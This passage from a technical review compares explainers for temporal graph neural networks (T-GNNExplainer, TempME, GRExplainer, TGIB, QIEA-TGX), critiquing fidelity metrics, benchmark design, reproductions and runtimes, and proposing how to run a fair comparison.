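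The fault affects deployment as well as evaluation. A deployed detector with this code would use the date whenever it scored an event involving a new account. An explanation that exposed this would be faithful, even though it would look strange.

### Searching for the score itself

T-GNNExplainer's tree search uses the model's output on the set of events it keeps as its reward, and factual fidelity is then calculated from the same output. Li, Wang and Yan stop training GRExplainer when its AUFSC has not improved for ten rounds, and they also use AUFSC as evidence that the explainer works.

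This is legitimate, since a post-hoc explainer may query the model as often as it likes, and the reported fidelity really is the model's response to the chosen events. But a better search is also better at finding flaws in the score. It will drop the approval from the mail explanation because that raises the score, and it will find histories with few events on which the detector's output happens to be too high.

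To estimate the size of this effect roughly, suppose the detector's logits on thinned histories contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1, independent from set to set. A single set chosen in advance would have an average error of 0, while the best of 500 sets with no real differences between them would have an error of about +3. Real errors on similar sets are correlated, which makes the effect smaller, but many published differences between explainers are also well below 3.

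A second score that the search did not optimise gives a partial check. If an explainer beats others on both its own reward and absolute probability difference, whether events are deleted or replaced with average ones, it has probably found events that matter to the model. Being scored on what the search optimises is somewhat less of a problem for counterfactual methods such as CoDy. Qu and colleagues judge these methods by the label changes they search for, but a counterfactual explanation is supposed to change the label, and most of the history stays in place.

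### Tests against known causes

All these scores come from running the model on altered inputs. The alternative is to compare an explanation with a cause known in advance, such as an attack that a simulator planted in the event stream. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses the term "plausibility" for agreement with an expected cause and distinguishes it from fidelity to the model's output.

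A model may not have learned to use the cause planted in its data. *Zorro* (2021), which introduces an explainer for static graphs, compares collecting true explanations to asking a trained model what it was thinking. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for static explainers, warns that it isn't always clear whether the model used the planted cause.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises three ways such tests can go wrong, which Faber and colleagues described in 2021. First, a detector may have a default answer. Suppose a simulator gives every fraud one pattern of payments and every ordinary purchase another. A detector can learn only the fraud pattern and treat everything else as ordinary. An explainer that doesn't find the purchase pattern behind an "ordinary" verdict is then correct, but the test counts it as a failure. Second, a test can be too easy if naming a node's nearest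 neighbours gives the expected answer without any reference to the model. Third, if the model has learned its task badly, a good explainer will not find the planted cause because the model doesn't use it.

A common test for static explainers plants a house-shaped pattern, a square with a triangle on top, in a graph. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle alone also leads to the correct prediction in nearly all cases. An explainer that returns only the triangle therefore gets a lower score for missing edges that the network may not need. The proposed remedy is to search for the smallest pattern that works for the particular network and use that as the correct answer. This answer better reflects what the network uses, but the search relies on the network's output on reduced graphs, so it again depends on how the network handles unfamiliar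 inputs.

In event graphs, a network can rely on events that no list of planted causes would include. TGAT did this on the generated dataset that exposed its fault. Sussek and Heindorf designed the dataset to isolate the effects of time, but TGAT solved the task through dummy events that were not in the data.

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) provides evidence in favour of fidelity scores. On three static datasets, scores for how often explanations were necessary and sufficient for a prediction correlated strongly with how well the explanations matched planted patterns. One of these datasets was the trees with rings, on which Zheng and colleagues found that ordinary fidelity had a weak correlation with the wrong sign. The 2022 paper tested whether the scores and the planted patterns favoured the same explainers, while Zheng and colleagues damaged one correct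 explanation by degrees. Fidelity may therefore separate a good method from a bad one but fail to rank explanations of similar quality.

Simulators allow a more direct check because they can produce the same long history with and without the planted attack. Neither version has unusually few events, so if the detector's score changes between them, the detector is responding to the attack. High accuracy alone doesn't establish that the detector does so.

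### What temporal models learn

Evidence suggests that temporal models often miss cues that seem obvious. In *What Do Temporal Graph Learning Models Learn?*, Hayes, Schumacher and Strohmaier (2025) trained more than 6,500 models of eight types, including TGAT and TGN, to see which of eight graph properties the models pick up in link prediction.

One experiment erased nearly all information about time by giving every training event the same timestamp. On Wikipedia, TGAT's area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.968 to 0.522. TGN's fell only from 0.985 to 0.967 on Wikipedia and from 0.908 to 0.904 on the Enron emails. If a simulator made the exact timing of events the cause of an outcome, an explainer for TGN could easily score lower for correctly reporting that timing hardly mattered to the model.

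All eight model types learned that popular nodes attract new links. In graphs built on that rule, the average predicted probability of a new link rose from about 0.1 for nodes with few connections to between 0.6 and 0.7 for those with the most. This is a problem for any explainer that returns a short list of events. Suppose a detector responds to how many messages an outside address has received, and the address has received 300. Removing any five of them will barely change the score. Every small explanation will therefore have low counterfactual fidelity because no small set of events accounts for the prediction, not because the explainer missed one.

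None of the models gave higher scores to recently seen links than to older ones. Hayes and colleagues drew the links at random for this experiment, so recency carried no information for the models to learn. The result shows that the models have no built-in preference for recent links, but they may still use recency when it helps. This is consistent with CoDy's results, where trying recent events first worked much better than a random order.

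They also took their models from DyGLib, the same software collection Sussek and Heindorf used. The dummy events may therefore have affected the results for TGAT, particularly in sparse graphs where many nodes have little history. All the experiments concern link prediction, and a detector trained on labelled attacks could learn quite different cues.

### Cohesiveness and other measures of readability

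Some scores don't involve the model at all. Chen and Ying argue that people understand an explanation better if its events are close together in the graph and in time, and they measure this as cohesiveness:

$$\text{Coh}(S) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} a_{ij} \cos(d_{ij}/T)$$

The sum runs over all pairs of the $n$ events in the explanation. The factor $a_{ij}$ is 1 if the two events are adjacent in the graph and 0 otherwise, $d_{ij}$ is the time between them, and $T$ is the length of the history. The cosine is meant to favour events close in time, but its argument never exceeds 1, so it never falls below 0.54, and the score mostly measures how many pairs are adjacent. In a year-long history, two adjacent events at opposite ends of the year still count more than half as much as two in the same minute.

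On Reddit with TGAT, TempME scored 0.057, attention weights 0.050 and T-GNNExplainer 0.040. Because the cosine has a lower limit, a score of 0.057 means that at most about 11% of the pairs were adjacent, so even the most cohesive explanations were fairly scattered.

Li, Wang and Yan report the logarithm of cohesiveness. On the MOOC data, GRExplainer scored −4.644, T-GNNExplainer −4.655 and TempME −5.081. If these are natural logarithms, GRExplainer's cohesiveness is only about 1% higher than T-GNNExplainer's. TempME came last, although it was the most cohesive method in Chen and Ying's tests on other datasets.

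An explainer could get a high score without ever running the detector, by returning a few consecutive events from one account. A faithful explanation may also have to include events that are unconnected or far apart in time. If two separate groups of attackers each contribute to an alert, the right events form two unconnected clusters. In a theft by an insider, the insider's first visit to a colleague's machine may come months before the theft.

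*Evaluating Explainability Techniques on Discrete-Time Graph Neural Networks* (Dileo, Zignani and Gaito, 2025) sets up a common framework for models that work on snapshots. It trains and tests explainers in a way that follows the graph's changes over time, and adds measures for the temporal side of an explanation. It also compares methods by fidelity, speed and readability, reporting each separately so that the trade-offs are visible. A comparable framework for event graphs would also have to specify how to delete a single event, including its traces in node memory, because fidelity scores aren't comparable between explainers that delete events differently.

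## Does guided search beat simpler methods?

In *Explaining Temporal Graph Models through an Explorer-Navigator Framework*, Xia and colleagues reported that T-GNNExplainer's AUFSC was up to about 50% higher than that of attention weights, PGExplainer and PBONE (occlusion). They compared the methods on link predictions by TGAT and TGN, using Wikipedia, Reddit and two simulated datasets. The 50% figure is the largest gain among these comparisons, so it doesn't show how often the search wins or whether a method that needs less computation comes close.

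### Two reproductions of T-GNNExplainer

Hamar and colleagues reran the experiments in 2024 and concluded that T-GNNExplainer beats the other methods on nearly all datasets and metrics. The table gives AUFSC values from m-krastev's repository for occlusion and for the tree search with three relevance models: the standard navigator, the stricter version based on the published description, and the untrained similarity measure. The scores appear to be on the logit scale, and the repository includes no measure of their spread.

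| Model and dataset | Occlusion | Search, standard navigator | Search, strict navigator | Search, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGAT, Wikipedia | 0.537 | 0.842 | 0.777 | 0.469 |
| TGAT, Reddit | 0.347 | 0.720 | 0.605 | 0.713 |
| TGAT, simulated 1 | 0.862 | 1.143 | 0.881 | 0.598 |
| TGAT, simulated 2 | 0.874 | 0.444 | 0.368 | 0.596 |
| TGN, Wikipedia | 0.751 | 1.467 | 1.494 | 0.398 |
| TGN, Reddit | 0.138 | 1.770 | 0.820 | 0.654 |
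| TGN, simulated 1 | 0.432 | 0.680 | 0.491 | 0.371 |
| TGN, simulated 2 | −0.616 | −1.056 | −1.460 | −1.285 |

With the standard navigator, the search beats occlusion in six of the eight settings and loses in both settings that use the second simulated dataset. The repository also lists the highest fidelity each method reached at any explanation size. On that measure, T-GNNExplainer beats all three competitors in five settings, ties in one and loses to occlusion in two. Across the two measures, it clearly wins 11 of 16 comparisons, which is fewer than "nearly all" implies.

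For TGAT on the second simulated dataset, the search's highest fidelity (1.155) is close to occlusion's (1.226), but occlusion's AUFSC is almost twice as high. The search evidently found good explanations of some sizes and poor ones of others.

The last column shows that when the tree search relies on the similarity measure, a weak guide, it scores below occlusion in six of the eight settings. PGExplainer, which uses the standard navigator's trained weights without any search, scores below occlusion in all eight. T-GNNExplainer's advantage therefore comes from combining the search with the trained navigator.

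The standard navigator also beats the strict one in seven settings, and its AUFSC is more than twice as high for TGN on Reddit. Rebuilding T-GNNExplainer from the published description alone would probably give worse results than using the code.

Ghasemi, Isaicu and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study of “Explaining Temporal Graph Models Through an Explorer-Navigator Framework”*, used the original code with minor adjustments and added the MOOC dataset. T-GNNExplainer came first on some metrics but not all, and every result was less pronounced than Xia and colleagues had claimed. Performance also differed between TGAT and TGN and depended on precise dataset specifications. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that simpler methods such as PBONE could be competitive with less computation.

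Both teams started from the original code, so they could confirm that it produces roughly the published pattern, but a fault in that code could affect all three sets of results.

Hamar and colleagues used a cap of 20 candidate events for their main results. They also tried caps of 5 and 10, but only on the simulated datasets, to study the trade-off between running time and fidelity. A search is hardly needed even with 10 candidates, because checking all 1,024 subsets takes only about twice as many runs as 500 rollouts and is certain to find the best explanation. With 20 candidates there are more than a million subsets, so a search becomes worthwhile.

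### Evolutionary search and random search

Mitani and Sasaki got a much worse result for T-GNNExplainer when they tested their own explainer, QIEA-TGX. QIEA-TGX uses a "quantum-inspired evolutionary algorithm", which runs on an ordinary computer. It stores two numbers for each candidate event, $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$, with $\alpha_i^2 + \beta_i^2 = 1$, and keeps the event with probability $\beta_i^2$. This probability starts at 1/2 for every event.

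In each round, QIEA-TGX draws a set of events using these probabilities and runs the model on it. If the set beats the best one so far, it becomes the new best. Otherwise, the algorithm adjusts the probability of each event that is in only one of the two sets, raising it if the event is in the best set and lowering it if not. The default shift is a rotation of 1.8 degrees, which takes a probability from 0.50 to 0.53. The algorithm also keeps all probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, so no event is permanently in or out.

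Suppose the best set so far in the outgoing-mail example is {e1, e3} (the logon and the first opening of the sensitive file), with a logit of 4. The next draw is {e3, e5} (the two openings), with a logit of 2. The logon's probability then rises, the second opening's falls, and the first opening's stays the same. The probabilities of the two openings can therefore become different, whereas a fixed relevance score would have to treat the openings alike.

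QIEA-TGX also avoids drawing events that can't reach the target. It draws first from events that involve the target's nodes, then from events two steps away only if a chosen event connects them to the target. This rule improved counterfactual fidelity by about 25% on Reddit but made almost no difference to factual explanations.

Mitani and Sasaki compared their method with several others, including random search, which draws whole sets of events and evaluates them with the model. They used only predictions that the model had got right. They allowed up to 220 candidate events, and an explanation could contain up to a fifth of them. The table shows the average fidelity on the probability scale, with standard deviations.

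| Setting | Random search | GreeDy | T-GNNExplainer | QIEA-TGX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual: TGAT, Wikipedia | 0.046 ± 0.13 | 0.060 ± 0.11 | 0.051 ± 0.10 | 0.066 ± 0.11 |
| Factual: TGN, Wikipedia | 0.078 ± 0.11 | 0.082 ± 0.10 | 0.070 ± 0.09 | 0.094 ± 0.11 |
| Factual: TGAT, Reddit | 0.053 ± 0.12 | 0.064 ± 0.12 | 0.047 ± 0.10 | 0.084 ± 0.12 |
| Factual: TGN, Reddit | 0.063 ± 0.11 | 0.081 ± 0.11 | 0.045 ± 0.08 | 0.087 ± 0.11 |
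| Counterfactual: TGAT, Wikipedia | 0.335 ± 0.26 | 0.568 ± 0.33 | 0.286 ± 0.24 | 0.560 ± 0.33 |
| Counterfactual: TGN, Wikipedia | 0.293 ± 0.21 | 0.352 ± 0.23 | 0.298 ± 0.21 | 0.443 ± 0.25 |
| Counterfactual: TGAT, Reddit | 0.257 ± 0.24 | 0.823 ± 0.23 | 0.184 ± 0.21 | 0.825 ± 0.20 |
| Counterfactual: TGN, Reddit | 0.121 ± 0.13 | 0.509 ± 0.32 | 0.076 ± 0.09 | 0.597 ± 0.27 |

Random search beats T-GNNExplainer in six of the eight settings, and GreeDy, which changes one event at a time, beats it in all eight. The counterfactual results are weaker evidence against T-GNNExplainer because Xia and colleagues designed it for factual explanations.

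The standard deviations in the factual rows are around 0.1, far larger than the gaps between methods. But they presumably describe variation between targets, and an average over many targets is more precise, so the gaps could still be meaningful. If each average covers 200 targets, the gap of 0.018 for TGN on Reddit has a standard error of about 0.01. The other factual gaps between random search and T-GNNExplainer are smaller than their standard errors. So random search hasn't clearly beaten T-GNNExplainer at factual explanations, but these results don't justify T-GNNExplainer's extra computation either.

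QIEA-TGX's lead needs the same caution. The "up to 31%" improvement that Mitani and Sasaki report matches the factual result for TGAT on Reddit, where QIEA-TGX leads GreeDy by 0.020. The two methods are practically equal on counterfactual explanations of TGAT, but QIEA-TGX has a more convincing lead on those of TGN. A conventional genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates good sets of events, did no better than random search overall, so evolutionary search alone doesn't explain the lead.

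### Why random search did so well

Random search does well partly because the size limit allows long explanations. A fifth of 220 candidates is 44 events. Suppose a good explanation only has to contain three particular events. A random set of 44 contains all three with a probability of about 0.8%, so 500 draws have a 98% chance of producing at least one such set. If five particular events were required, that chance would fall to 12%. Analysts would rather have short explanations, but if explanations were limited to five events, the chance of finding even the required three in 500 draws would be about 0.3%.

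In one of Mitani and Sasaki's examples, guided search had a much larger advantage over random search for the counterfactual explanation than for the factual one. They searched 60 earlier events to explain why TGAT predicted that a Wikipedia user would not edit a certain page. For the factual explanation, random search reached a fidelity of 0.128 and QIEA-TGX reached 0.138. For the counterfactual explanation, random search reached 0.540 and QIEA-TGX reached 0.855. GreeDy's counterfactual explanation, with a fidelity of 0.854, included eight events between the same two nodes, and random draws rarely contain all eight.

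The size of the candidate pool may also have hurt T-GNNExplainer, which usually searches 20 or 25 events. If it started from all 220, it had to remove 176 to reach the size limit, and 500 rollouts could try each possible first removal only about twice. If it searched only its usual 20 or 25, it could choose from only a small part of the pool. Mitani and Sasaki don't say which it did.

Too few runs of the model are a less likely cause. Mitani and Sasaki stopped QIEA-TGX after 500 sets or ten minutes. They describe T-GNNExplainer as slow because it runs the model so often, and they describe random search as much faster. T-GNNExplainer probably had more runs, unless a time limit cut it short.

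A poor navigator would explain more of T-GNNExplainer's weak results. PGExplainer's factual scores in this study were all negative, from −0.102 to −0.252. If the navigator shared PGExplainer's weights, as it does in m-krastev's repository, the search may have started with bad guidance, and the results with the similarity measure showed how much that can harm a search. Sussek and Heindorf also got poor results for T-GNNExplainer, which they ran without its trained navigator.

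The scale also compresses the factual results, because a correct prediction often has a high probability, which leaves little room for improvement. The alert in the mail example has a probability of 0.95, so no explanation can score above 0.05.

The findings of Hamar and colleagues and of Mitani and Sasaki therefore don't contradict each other. In one study, a well-guided search over about 20 candidates usually beat occlusion. In the other, a search that may have been badly guided did no better than random draws when choosing from up to 220 candidates. The first study didn't include random search, so it can't show how much of T-GNNExplainer's success comes from simply trying hundreds of sets and keeping the best.

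### TempME and recurring patterns

TempME learns which kinds of patterns matter, so it doesn't need a long search for each target. Chen and Ying build explanations from temporal motifs, which are small connected groups of events, here with at most three nodes and three events. To collect a motif, TempME starts at one of the target's two nodes and samples an earlier event that involves it. It then samples a still earlier event involving any node reached so far, and repeats this until the motif is complete.

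In the mail example, a walk back from the employee's account could pick the second opening of the file (e5), the first opening (e3) and the logon (e1). These three events form one motif and give a logit of 4 on their own. A two-event explanation could do as well, but TempME selects whole motifs, so it includes the redundant opening.

A small network turns each motif into a vector, using the order and age of its events and how often each pair of nodes appears in the sample. It then gives the motif an importance between 0 and 1. Training minimises

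$$-\log P(y \mid S) + \beta\left[(1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{1-p} + s\sum_i q_i \log\frac{s\,q_i}{p\,m_i}\right]$$

where $S$ contains the events of the chosen motifs and $y$ is the model's original label. The average importance is $s$, and $p$ is a preset value for it. The share of importance that goes to motifs of type $i$ is $q_i$, and $m_i$ is that type's share in a version of the history with the order of events shuffled. The bracket is zero when $s = p$ and every $q_i = m_i$. A type of motif can therefore gain extra importance only if it helps to preserve the prediction.

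On Wikipedia, replacing the shuffled history with equal probabilities lowered TempME's score from 85.8 to 85.6 for TGAT and from 95.8 to 94.6 for TGN. Removing the information about time lowered the TGAT score to 79.4, so the age of events matters more than the comparison with a shuffled history.

Chen and Ying measured how often explanations preserve the original label (100 is perfect). They used six datasets and three models: TGAT, TGN and GraphMixer (a temporal network built from simple feed-forward layers). TempME scored higher than T-GNNExplainer in 15 of the 18 combinations. The gap was largest for TGAT on student messages, where TempME scored 76.5 (± 0.8) and T-GNNExplainer scored 68.3 (± 2.6). For TGAT on Wikipedia, their scores were nearly equal, at 85.8 and 85.7.

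T-GNNExplainer beat the random baseline in all 18 settings, but this baseline was not a random search, so the result need not conflict with Mitani and Sasaki's. The baseline took only 0.02 seconds per explanation on Wikipedia, about as long as reading off attention weights, so it must have drawn a random set without testing hundreds of alternatives. In the mail example, a single random pair of events has an average logit of 1.2, while the best of ten random pairs has an 89% chance of reaching 4.

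Even single random draws preserved the label well in some settings, scoring 91.9 for TGN on Wikipedia. T-GNNExplainer's tree search scored 93.5 there, and GNNExplainer scored 95.6. At least one of the two masking methods, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, beat the tree search in six of the 18 settings.

### GRExplainer and generated explanations

Li, Wang and Yan's GRExplainer generates an explanation as a small graph, one node at a time. It orders the nodes around the target event by time and uses two recurrent networks. One tracks the graph generated so far, and the other estimates the probability that each new node connects to each earlier node. GRExplainer then keeps the original interactions that match the likely connections.

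The generator starts afresh for every target. Over up to 50 rounds, GRExplainer generates an explanation, runs the model on it and adjusts the generator to minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{size}} \sum A_{\text{sub}} - \lambda_{\text{weight}}\, |\hat{y} - y|$$

where $A_{\text{sub}}$ records the connections in the explanation, $\hat{y}$ is the model's output on it and $y$ the output on the full graph. Li, Wang and Yan say that the second term keeps the two outputs close, but with the minus sign, minimising this formula would push them apart. Either the sign is a misprint or the generator learns something other than what they describe.

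In the mail example, if each node appears only once in the sequence, the account and the sensitive file share a single connection. GRExplainer would then keep both openings or neither. This is wasteful in a factual explanation but useful in a counterfactual one, where both openings must be removed.

The tests measure counterfactual fidelity on 100 targets from each event dataset. For TGAT, the table shows the highest fidelity reached at any explanation size.

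| Dataset | T-GNNExplainer | TempME | GRExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | −0.066 | 0.235 | 0.753 |
| Wikipedia | −0.034 | 0.001 | 0.567 |
| MOOC | −0.029 | 0.008 | 0.818 |

GRExplainer outperforms the two methods it was compared with by a large margin, but both are factual explainers, so a comparison with CoDy or GreeDy would have been more informative. The study also doesn't report the spread of its results or include a random baseline.

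In an ablation, replacing GRExplainer's time order with a random order barely changed fidelity and sometimes improved it slightly. But it made GRExplainer slower, and the total time for TGN on MOOC rose from 885 to 3,129 seconds. Time order therefore seems to make GRExplainer faster without helping it choose better events.

### TGIB, a model that explains itself

TGIB, a model by Seo and colleagues, needs no separate explainer. It compares each candidate event with the target and gives the event a probability of staying in the history. During training, it randomly hides events according to these probabilities and predicts the target from the rest. A penalty pulls every probability towards a preset value, so an event's probability moves away from that value only if this improves the predictions. The events with the highest probabilities then serve as the explanation. On Wikipedia, TGIB predicts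 links with an average precision of 99.4%, compared with 95.3% for TGAT.

The next table gives label-preservation scores on the same scale as the TempME tests. All columns are for explanations of TGAT except the last, which is for TGIB's explanations of its own predictions.

| Dataset | Random draw | T-GNNExplainer | TempME | TGIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 70.9 | 85.7 | 85.8 | 88.1 |
| Student messages | 54.5 | 68.3 | 76.5 | 87.1 |
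| US Senate co-sponsors | 54.2 | 90.4 | 96.1 | 93.3 |
| Votes in Canada's parliament | 51.7 | 80.7 | 84.5 | 89.7 |
| Enron emails | 48.9 | 82.0 | 81.9 | 83.6 |

Seo and colleagues left TempME out of their comparison, although it scores higher than TGIB on the Senate data. Their figures for the other methods, including the standard deviations, match Chen and Ying's to the last digit, so they are probably copies and not an independent confirmation of how T-GNNExplainer performs.

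TGIB is trained throughout on histories with missing events, so short explanations resemble its training data more than they resemble TGAT's. This gives it a further advantage even if the events it chooses are no better.

### How long an explanation takes

Chen and Ying timed explanations of TGAT, and Seo and colleagues got similar times for the methods both groups tested. The GRExplainer times below are Li, Wang and Yan's total times divided by 100 targets. They come from different hardware, so only large differences are meaningful.

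| Method | Seconds, Wikipedia | Seconds, Reddit | Preparation beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.08 | 0.08 | training |
| TGIB | 0.11 | 0.53 | training the model itself |
| TempME | 0.13 | 0.15 | collecting motifs and training |
| GNNExplainer | 8.24 | 10.44 | none |
| GRExplainer | 24.9 | 37.2 | none |
| T-GNNExplainer | 26.9 | 83.7 | training the navigator |

Once prepared, TempME is about 200 times faster than T-GNNExplainer on Wikipedia and more than 500 times faster on Reddit. But when Li, Wang and Yan included preparation time, TempME was slower than T-GNNExplainer. In their comparison for TGAT, GRExplainer took up to 91.7% less time than T-GNNExplainer and up to 97.4% less than TempME.

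Both findings can be true, because nearly all of TempME's running time is preparation. A reduction of 97.4% means TempME took about 38 times as long as GRExplainer to explain 100 targets. GRExplainer's time grows with every target and TempME's hardly does, so the two would take the same time at roughly 3,850 targets. A security team with more alerts than that from one detector would save time with TempME, while a team that retrains its detector every week and investigates 50 alerts in between would be better off with GRExplainer.

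Neither comparison includes occlusion. If T-GNNExplainer's 26.9 seconds on Wikipedia correspond to 500 runs of the model, occlusion with 25 candidates would take about 1.4 seconds and need no preparation.

### What a fair test would hold equal

In a fair test, every explainer would explain the same detector with the same weights. Trace2Vec's comparison with T-GNNExplainer apparently changed the detector along with the search, and TGIB's comparison did so by design. The test should also include at least one detector trained on labelled attacks, because all the head-to-head results in this section concern link prediction.

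Every explainer should also choose from the same list of candidate events. The test has to specify what happens to events outside the list and, for a detector with node memory, whether every method rebuilds the memories.

The budget should be measured in model runs, because running time also depends on the code and the hardware. Each method could get 25, 100 and 500 runs per target, with training runs for a navigator or TempME reported separately and averaged over a stated number of alerts. Every such test should include random search and occlusion. If T-GNNExplainer beat random search with 500 runs each, the improvement would be due to the tree and its navigator.

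Researchers should set explanation size as a number of events, such as one, three, five or ten, rather than as a share of the candidate events. With 20 candidates and at most five events per explanation, there are 21,699 possible explanations. At 20 runs per second, checking them all would take 18 minutes per target, or about 30 hours for 100 targets. Researchers could then report how far each method falls short of the best possible explanation, as well as which method comes first.

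Factual and counterfactual explainers need separate comparisons. Each comparison should use one score that suits the explainers' goal and another that none of the searches optimised. Researchers should compare methods target by target, because some predictions are easier to explain than others. For TGN on Reddit, the average gap between random search and T-GNNExplainer is 0.018. If the difference between two methods varied across targets with a standard deviation of 0.1, a test would need about 240 targets to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.
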